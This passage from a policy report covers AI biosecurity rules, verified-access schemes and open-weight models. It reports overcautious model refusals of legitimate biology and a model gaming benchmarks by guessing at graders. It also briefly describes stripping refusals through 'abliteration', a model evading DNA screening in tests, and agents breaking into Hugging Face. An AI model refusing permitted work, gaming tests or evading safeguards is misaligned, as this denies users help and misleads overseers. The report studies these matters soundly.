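
Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because developers control the models and provide much of the funding. AI companies contributed to the cost of BioTIER. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised the trial's publication. An evaluator may also hesitate to embarrass a developer if it needs access to that developer's next model.

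The published work gives some grounds for trust. Hong and colleagues registered the trial's design before it began, and the people who assessed the results did not know which participants had used models. BioTIER's funders had no part in its design or analysis and did not review the paper before submission. SecureBio relied on OpenAI for early access to GPT-5.5, yet within months it reported the fall in the model's refusals.

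Good conduct by one organisation is still a weak basis for a legal duty. A developer that chooses its evaluator and controls what the evaluator sees can influence the result without asking for changes to the findings. Regulators could reduce that influence by charging developers a fee, choosing the evaluator themselves, and setting minimum access in the rules. The Commission already pays for biological tests with public money through its contract with the FAR.AI group, but the evaluators will depend on developers for access to non-public versions of a model unless the Commission orders it.

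## Access for legitimate biologists

A refusal test measures how often a model declines dangerous requests, but not whether the person asking had a good reason. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic points out that researchers developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about growing viruses or purifying toxins would hinder both kinds of work.

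*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same question may be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. A safety system based only on the question's content will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. The paper proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users, so someone would have to decide who qualifies.

### Requests refused by mistake

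Some of the best evidence of wrongful refusals comes from August 2026, when Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model. In the company's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. It still generally caught dangerous and dual-use requests, so most of what the old filter stopped was probably harmless, such as questions about lab results, symptoms or coursework.

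Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very likely benign. The company also continued to block requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. But it had promoted the model at launch as a leading tool for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

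In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA so that they can find the microbe causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, marked Opus 5's answer at 75% and the two best open-weight answers, one of which cost five cents, at 85%.

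The refusal withheld nothing that was hard to find elsewhere, and it gave two legitimate scientists a reason to switch to models whose developers have less control over how people use them. One case cannot show how often such refusals happen. Constantinides also found Claude's filters erratic. In the same week, Opus refused to explain what a k-mer (a short stretch of genetic sequence) is but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

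BioTIER and Wintermute's test confirm that models refuse legitimate biology requests, but both used requests that researchers assembled for testing, so they do not show how often this happens in practice. Developers could measure how often they refuse working biologists' requests, since they hold the records, but no mandate requires them to publish the figure.

### How verified access works

Under verified access, the developer judges the user as well as the request. An organisation applies, proves who it is and describes its research. If the developer approves, it loosens the filters for that organisation's accounts, continues to monitor the accounts, and withdraws access if something looks wrong.

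OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They may use the access only for the activities in their approved application, which can include vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching. The terms also cover the organisation's own precautions, such as channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats.

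A customer that suspects misuse or unauthorised access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. This private contract provides the early warnings that the California and New York incident rules lack, but the warnings go to OpenAI rather than the government. OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) similarly allows the company to limit, suspend or terminate any user's account on suspicion of a violation.

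Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but blocks anything associated with making a weapon. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

Outside proposals try to make the checks more systematic. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which is mainly about protein-design tools, would rely on research institutions to vouch for their own staff. Developers would also monitor the tools' outputs and use, and institutions that supervise negligently would face consequences. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would match the strictness of the checks to the risk of the tool, so that low-risk tools stay easy to get. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) identifies the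 other principle of NTI's framework as balancing security against equitable access for legitimate researchers.

Institutional checks work best against novices, who rarely have a laboratory to vouch for them. The checks are much weaker against a government weapons programme, which can supply a real institute, qualified staff and a plausible grant application. The people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists, and one of the projects was for a military research institute. A developer has to identify such users from what they ask over weeks or months.

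Monitoring also matters because verified accounts can be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that business customers' credentials have been stolen and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But a drug company may not want its unpublished compounds in a developer's logs. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a proposed solution that keeps the logs in cloud storage the customer controls, and it planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

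### The programmes in 2026

The main programmes differ in whom they admit and in which models they open.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and research purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for biological work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a public benefit, strong governance and secure systems | A specialised life-sciences model |
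| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology |
| Anthropic, team plan for scientists | Lead researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions | Free or discounted subscriptions, but only Opus-class models for biology and chemistry |

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, includes a government ID check and asks for a designated person accountable for safety. A month later, the company announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind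 to academic research labs*. It has a separate scheme for biodefence developers and government partners, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subsidised seats. Standard seats are free for a year, and projects can apply for up to $50,000 in credits. The plan excludes industrial research, as Torres (2026) notes in *No. 024*, so a vaccine start-up would not qualify. At the time, Anthropic was also working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists its strongest class of models, and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life scientists Mythos. Separately, Anthropic says applicants for its rare-disease grants may get exemptions if the biology filters interfere with their projects.

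Google released Co-Scientist, an AI research assistant, in August. Torres groups it with the other two companies' products for scientists, but such products don't necessarily provide verified access. A company can sell one while leaving its ordinary biology filters in place, which is roughly what Anthropic does with its team plan. Google DeepMind has restricted access to AlphaFold 3, a specialised tool that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Since 2024 it has supplied the model's weights to academics on request for non-commercial use, a condition that protects its commercial interests at least as much as biosecurity.

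### What the mandates require

No mandate specifies who may receive help with sensitive biological work. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does not mention users' identity. The code of practice lists restricting access to vetted users as an optional safeguard, but does not specify what vetting should involve.

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act require a developer to describe its safeguards, which could include customer checks. Neither law requires such checks or gives researchers a right to use a model. At the federal level, neither Executive Order 14409 nor the White House Accord, as reported, sets conditions that users must meet to get biological help from a model. The June 2026 restriction on Fable did limit who could use a model, but it was based on nationality and prompted by hacking.

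Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the five misuse cases, that there are "no legal guardrails" against nefarious use. That is too broad, since both states can penalise a developer for abandoning its published safeguards. But she is right that no legal guardrails determine who may get the help.

Suppose a virologist at a 12-person institute in Portugal is developing a chikungunya vaccine. One developer rejects her application because the institute has nobody responsible for preventing insider threats. Another admits her after a letter from a partner university. Both developers are based in California and have signed the European code.

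Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would help her against the first developer. The Act gives her no right to the model or to an explanation of the refusal. The AI Office could remind the company that the code encourages developers to preserve beneficial research, but could not fine it for being too cautious. In California, the attorney general would have to show that the company broke a promise or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a company is unlikely to promise in a safety framework that it will give small institutes access. Other laws might apply if the developer had refused her because of her nationality, but probably not if it had refused her because her institute is small.

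Regulators could do more about the second developer. The AI Office could ask how the company vets applicants, since the company's Model Report must justify the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If the vetting was so weak that the risk exceeded the company's own limits, the Commission could order changes. California could seek a penalty if the company had promised in its framework to inspect every institution but accepted a letter instead. New York could do the same from January 2027.

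Both decisions could be lawful even though they contradict each other. The laws also encourage developers to refuse applicants, because they can punish a developer for admitting the wrong person but not for refusing a legitimate biologist. Developers have a commercial reason to admit paying customers, but a 12-person institute brings in little revenue.

### Customer checks for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order for researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Their screening also began as a voluntary practice, but governments have at least tried to specify the checks.

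In April 2024 the White House published a framework for screening synthetic DNA and RNA, under the same Biden order that created the reporting duty for AI developers. As a condition of funding, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The suppliers would compare each order with known sequences of concern, verify that a customer who ordered one had a legitimate use for it, keep records and report suspicious orders.

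The funding condition was due to start in spring 2025. That May, Trump's Executive Order 14292 gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August without a replacement, leaving suppliers and grant holders waiting for rules that both administrations had said they wanted.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Klobuchar and the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would make the checks a legal duty by directing the Commerce Department to write rules requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. This would close the framework's main gap, which was that privately funded buyers could use suppliers that did no screening. An open letter republished by HEAL Security supports mandatory screening with record-keeping and calls it "a rare moment of agreement" among groups that often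 disagree.

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require sellers of sensitive biotechnology products, including certain synthetic DNA, to check that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions. The AI Act does not require AI developers to do either. If the draft becomes law in this form, a virologist in Portugal would have to pass a legally required check to order viral DNA, but whether a model would tell her how to use it would depend on the developer's own policy.

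Several features of DNA screening would work for AI. The strictest checks apply only to orders that contain something dangerous, so most customers never have to justify their research. AI developers could leave textbook biology open to everyone and ask for proof only when a request reaches, for example, ways of making a virus more transmissible. A duty to report suspicious customers would also help, because a customer refused by one company can try the next, as the chikungunya platform did automatically. Research funders could require grant holders to use models from developers that meet a standard.

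DNA suppliers' screening methods transfer badly to AI models. A supplier can compare a sequence with a list, but the danger of a question depends on its context, and a user can spread a project over many conversations. Even the list has limits, since suppliers handle sequences unlike anything in nature case by case, according to NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*. A supplier also has days to investigate an order before shipping it, and knows the delivery address. A model answers within seconds, so the developer has to verify the user beforehand.

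### A national access standard

SecureBio proposes a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default. It argues that companies now make these decisions largely on their own, which results in a mix of broad restrictions on some groups of users and, in some cases, open releases. A national standard would make the rules consistent.

The proposal is only a paragraph long, so most of the design remains open. The standard would need to define which capabilities count as advanced and what proof of identity and purpose is enough. SecureBio leaves policymakers to decide who should declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The most useful version for researchers would let them prove their credentials once and use the result with every developer.

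Verification raises serious privacy concerns because it requires identity documents and a description of unpublished research. A central register of everyone who works on dangerous pathogens would also attract spies and thieves. An independent verifier could reduce the exposure by telling developers only that a person qualifies and for what kind of work. But if each developer's logs stayed with its customers, as in Anthropic's new system, it would be hard to detect one user dividing a weapons project among several models.

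A standard could also shut out small and foreign laboratories. A large university already has compliance staff and background checks, but a 12-person institute may have neither. OpenAI's biology terms also make most customers cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone breaks the terms while using their access, and a small institute may be unable to insure against that risk. A foreign laboratory might be unknown to American verifiers, even if it is close to the outbreaks that vaccine researchers most need to study. Larger institutions could sponsor smaller ones, and the standard could recognise foreign regulators' checks. Scientists with no institution would still be hard to accommodate.

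The third objection is that, if the standard only set minimum checks, a developer could still turn away a fully verified researcher without giving a reason. But requiring developers to admit everyone who qualifies would go too far, because they may see worrying behaviour that the verifier cannot. A reasonable compromise would let developers suspend an account at once but require them to give reasons (unless these would reveal how to evade the safeguards), decide applications within a fixed time and accept outside review.

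Congress would also have to decide who runs the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists observes that no single agency has the authority to drive a solution across the government when American leaders recognise a new biosecurity problem. An access standard needs both CAISI's understanding of the models and the health agencies' knowledge of laboratories, and without a lead agency it could stall as the DNA framework did.

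## Developers and models the mandates do not reach

A national access standard would bind only the developers that the law covers. Legislators now decide which developers to cover mainly by training compute, and California and New York also use revenue. Neither compute nor revenue measures how much information about viruses a model contains.

### Four models under three laws

Suppose four developers each release a general-purpose model in Europe, California and New York. Model A took 5 x 10^24 operations to train and Model B took 3 x 10^25. Models C and D took 2 x 10^26 each, but C's developer earns $50 million a year and D's earns $2 billion. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the developers will have these duties:

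| Model | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 x 10^24 | Technical documentation and a copyright policy, but no duty to assess biological risk | None | None |
| B: 3 x 10^25 | Test the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | None | None |
| C: 2 x 10^26, $50 million | Same as B | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident and no whistleblower rules |
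| D: 2 x 10^26, $2 billion | Same as B | C's duties, plus a published framework, risk summaries and civil penalties | Much the same as C's duties plus a framework, risk summaries, penalties and a disclosure statement |

Model A is at half the European threshold. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but would first need a reason to examine it. Model B is at three times the European threshold but less than a third of the American one, so its developer would have no obligations under the California and New York mandates even if it earned $10 billion a year.

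Models C and D could be identical and give users the same help with a pathogen, but only D's developer has to publish its biological thresholds and faces a state fine for ignoring them. The EU gives both developers the same duties, though its maximum fine would take a larger share of the smaller company's revenue. C's developer could be fined up to €15 million, roughly a third of its revenue, and D's about $60 million, or 3% of its revenue.

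### Why compute and revenue miss biological ability

Among general-purpose models of the same generation, those trained with more compute are usually better at most subjects, including biology. Distillation weakens that link. If A's developer could get enough of D's answers about failed virology experiments and train A on them, A might come close to D in that subject with a fortieth of the compute. New York's June 2025 bill covered cheaper models distilled from larger ones, but the amendment removed that rule.

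The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, of distilling American models. Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models on coding benchmarks but scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, where they averaged 76.2%. If the accusation is right, distillation copies abilities unevenly, and a regulator could not infer a distilled model's biological ability from its performance in other subjects.

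Specialised training has a similar effect. A developer can take a modest general-purpose model and train it further on virology papers and laboratory records, using far less compute than the original training. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for specialisation by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Revenue is an even weaker guide. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the American threshold of $500 million. At that rate, Z.ai would pass the threshold in 2028 and could first count as a large developer in 2029, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. A company that gives its model away may also reach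 millions of users without earning much from them.

Legislators still have good reasons to use compute and revenue thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records of the chips used, whereas a model's biological ability becomes clear only after training. The revenue test spares start-ups. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Australia, counted only three models that exceeded California's thresholds when Newsom signed SB 53.

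In their Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend federal rules that use both compute and biological capability thresholds. If the rules covered only models that exceeded both, a model below the compute threshold would escape them even if it exceeded the capability threshold. Rules that covered models exceeding either threshold would catch it, but would require testing many small models. An inexpensive benchmark could screen these models so that only those that scored well would need full evaluations.

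### What a download removes

Open-weight models are not exempt from the mandates. The AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk, and the American laws make no exception for them. But the developer's filters and account checks do not apply to a downloaded copy. The only safeguard that remains is the model's refusals, which a user can remove with further training or by "abliteration" (editing the weights to suppress refusals).

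The remaining safeguard, the model's own refusals, does little in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested it with its refusals intact, so these results are a lower limit on what a determined user could get. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

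A developer also cannot repair a model that people have already downloaded. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of OpenAI's flagship model, with its separate filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused all of them. SecureBio found the fault before release, but OpenAI could have corrected it for every user afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model could only publish a better version and hope that people switched to it.

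Laws can therefore do little about an open-weight model after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do after further training. By that standard, an open model would cross a danger threshold with less ability at release than a closed one. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that the copy still fell short of OpenAI's High threshold.

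### How far open models trail in biology

Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models range from about three to eight months. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated a gap of about four months, but it used a generous definition of catching up, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

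There are fewer results for biology, and they differ on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, while the best closed model scored 81.1%. The gap was wider in *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tested whether models could reach the findings of recent biomedical studies. Given the data and tools, open-weight models passed 70% of tasks on average and closed models passed 89%. Without the data, the averages were 26% and 40%. The benchmark has only 25 tasks, and the open-weight models tested did not include a Kimi model.

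Some open models may also look better on tests than they are in use. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model roughly five months older, on tests of drug development and large biological datasets. But much of Kimi K3's reasoning consisted of guesses about what a "grader" wanted, even when there was no grader. A model trained to satisfy graders may be less useful for troubleshooting a failed experiment, where the right answer isn't already known.

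None of these tests measures how much a model would help someone develop a weapon. The closest comparison is from August 2025, when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Government testers have since looked more closely at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, focused on it.

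Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High risk that July. Both dates are at least 16 months before December 2026, and 16 months is twice the longest of these estimates. A rough inference is that the best open models have probably passed the point at which the leading closed developers decided that strong biological safeguards were necessary, unless open models lag much further in biology than in general ability.

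### Chinese developers and Chinese rules

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they are widely used. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

European law can apply to these companies, since offering a model for download in the EU can count as placing it on the market. But the EU would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no European office or customers, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies already downloaded. California and New York would have similar difficulty enforcing their laws against a developer that did no business in either state.

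China's own rules do not fill the gap. Its main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and deals mostly with content. It sets no biological threshold and does not require uplift tests. The 2025 edition of the country's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework does list the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk.

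The Chinese government has not decided how to treat open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and reads this as a long-standing refusal to choose between the two. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change because Chinese models were catching up so fast. A Chinese rule requiring biological tests before open release would probably do more to narrow this gap than any amendment to SB 53.

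These developers have made only limited commitments of their own. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, agreeing to publish a frontier framework. But CAISI found that the company had reported no results from safeguard tests for GLM-5.2. Goldsmith writes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that many foreign laboratories have not committed to the standards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. He recommends that the United States seek common screening standards with China for laboratories that develop dangerous agents.

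Meta has shown that a company can test an open model under a published framework. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses whether releasing an open-weight programming model would add to two risks: the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Meta used some private tests that correspond directly to work on harmful agents. It concluded that release was unlikely to add to either risk, though this is easier to conclude for a programming model than for a leading general-purpose one.

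### Biological design models

A biological design model works with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and might propose a protein that binds to a given target. California's law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the European duties also depend on a model's generality. A model that only designs proteins probably falls outside all three laws.

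Even if the definitions covered such models, the compute thresholds would exclude most of them. Evo 2, an open genomic model from the Arc Institute in California, took roughly 2 x 10^24 operations to train. That is twenty times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, but a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, though no mandate required this. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

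Design models are dangerous mainly in expert hands, because a novice would not know what to ask for or how to make the result. They can also weaken other defences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites 2025 research in which such models redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening programs missed them.

Restricting biological design tools alone might not achieve much for long. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra published papers and asked it to rebuild the biological AI tools they described. A version of the model without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance. Someone with an equally capable general-purpose model without safeguards might be able to recreate a tool that its developer had withheld. A mandate on general-purpose models can therefore protect against some misuse of specialised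 ones.

### Models that stay inside a company

Some of the most capable design models are not released publicly. NTI reports that the drug developers Nabla Bio and Isomorphic Labs keep their latest models private, while the protein-design model RFdiffusion3 is open source. Keeping models private restricts access to them, but NTI notes that it may also leave outsiders knowing less about what the models can do.

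For general-purpose models, coverage depends on the developer's size and on which law applies. If D's developer used its model only for its own drug research, it would still have to assess the risk and send California regular summaries. C's developer would have to do neither, and would have to publish a transparency report only when it released the model. In Europe, the Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A company could therefore owe regulators almost nothing even though a rogue employee with a helpful-only model could be a greater biological danger than any customer.

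### Whether open models make the controls pointless

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers can keep powerful AI from malicious people once comparable models are free to download. SecureBio supports strong safeguards against biological misuse, but similarly writes that they "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are available.

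Legitimate users already switch models when one refuses a request. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Attackers can switch models too. If they do this often enough, the controls mostly inconvenience honest scientists, and a mandate adds compliance costs.

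Anthropic's five misuse cases give mixed evidence on how readily people switch to other models. The chikungunya platform automatically sent refused questions to a competitor's model. But the bird flu researcher kept using two weak Claude models for weeks, although better open models were available. People don't always find or bother with the best substitute, so a control that a determined expert can avoid may still hinder others.

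Controls also give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models in these terms, though it was writing about hacking. The gap of three to eight months is too short to produce a vaccine, but in that time DNA suppliers could update their screening and governments could run an uplift trial on the closed model. The delay recurs with each generation, so the best unguarded model is always some months behind the best guarded one, but this helps little if nobody uses the time.

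Another reply is that the most valuable help may remain restricted. NTI observes that advanced biological capabilities are concentrating in managed-access programmes for businesses and that useful biological data is increasingly proprietary. Open developers cannot easily copy either. This matters most for the higher threshold, which concerns new threats. Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their September 2026 models had not reached it. When a closed model does, its controls will at first restrict access to an ability that no open model offers, whatever help novices can already get from open models.

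Developers can also misuse the substitution argument, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open models are usually judged by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that posed by existing models and technologies, and warns that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total risk would rise by 63%, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

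The argument that physical barriers remain has weakened. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models gave novices no clear advantage, which seemed to show that text cannot replace practice at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that much of the advice had been wrong. It included errors, such as the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, that models from 2026 did not make. Bad advice was therefore part of the barrier in 2025. Better models remove that part, and open models will improve too.

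An attacker would usually still need synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones, whichever model helped to write them. But a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading that screening. OpenAI's public safeguards blocked every such request, but users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model of equal ability. On current estimates, suppliers may have only months to improve their screening before such a model arrives.

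## Evidence on whether mandates changed developers' practice

Most of the developers that the mandates clearly cover had written frameworks before any law required one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025, four months before the EU released its code and six months before California enacted SB 53. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and eleven dealt with the security of model weights, according to METR. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies announced more than half of them in 2025. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish by the Paris summit in February 2025, which probably explains the timing better than the coming laws do.

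Any effect of the mandates should therefore appear as changes between earlier and later versions of the same documents, or in what companies did after the laws applied. The European duties took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. European enforcement began in August 2026.

### Anthropic's voluntary and legal frameworks

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the spring of 2025, before any of those dates, and no law required either change. In March it made the policy stricter by adding a capability threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons (Anthropic, 2026). In May, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, it loosened the policy by narrowing the security part of ASL-3 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

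Anthropic plainly wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework because of SB 53. It published the framework as a separate document on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major developer. According to Anthropic, the framework covers hacking, sabotage by AI models, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it sorts models into tiers for each risk.

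Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes the changes. The company removed language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. It also stopped promising to protect future models' weights against theft by state-level attackers, and now recommends this protection for the whole industry.

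Anthropic kept the safeguards that matter most for biology today. Under the new policy, it will maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models past its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models. The commitments it weakened were mainly about more dangerous future models, and even the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones.

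Anthropic's December compliance framework covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but its February voluntary policy did not. SB 53 counts both as sources of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not easily have left them out of the framework. This is the clearest case of a mandate preserving coverage that a voluntary policy dropped. However, the difference in scope does not show that Anthropic ran any extra tests, and it has no bearing on biology, which both documents cover.

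Anthropic has kept editing its voluntary policy. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind, and it did not need a regulator's approval to do so.

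### Looser wording at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks around the time the European duties took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the old and new texts line by line in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, tied its CBRN threshold to specific kinds of help, such as providing scientific protocols with both peaceful and military uses, and assisting with a self-replicating agent. Version 3.0, published that September after Google had signed the EU code, refers instead to uplift in "reference scenarios". It also introduced the clause that lets the company cite rivals' models when justifying a release.

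Google DeepMind made its biological threshold harder for outsiders to apply, but it broadened its framework in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, credits the company with adding coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. The code may well have prompted the addition of manipulation, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

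xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders attack its safeguards. The final version, from August, says only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately also became something the company may do. The final text dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

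xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. It published a card the next month. California now requires such a report from a developer of xAI's size by the day of release, if the model is above the computing threshold. But xAI had begun to publish before SB 53 became law, so the company may have been responding to criticism.

Stelling and colleagues point out that neither company explained its changes when it made them. A company can improve its tests while simplifying what it publishes, so a vaguer text does not prove weaker practice. But outsiders could not tell whether practice had weakened.

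OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, included a team effort to find dangers the company had not yet thought of. The current version has no equivalent, and it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The news site TensorFeed (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework, as Anthropic had done.

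A mandate may not change much at a company that had done little beforehand, such as the French developer Mistral AI. Mistral promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework and later signed the whole EU code, but by June 2026 it had not published a framework. It may have given the AI Office a confidential one, which the code requires if any of its models are in the systemic-risk class. California would require Mistral to publish a framework only if it passed the state's revenue and computing thresholds.

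### Scores before and after

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its index, published in July. The experts used 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Seven of the companies were also in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) a year earlier. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The last column covers only the code's safety chapter.

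| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Signed the EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
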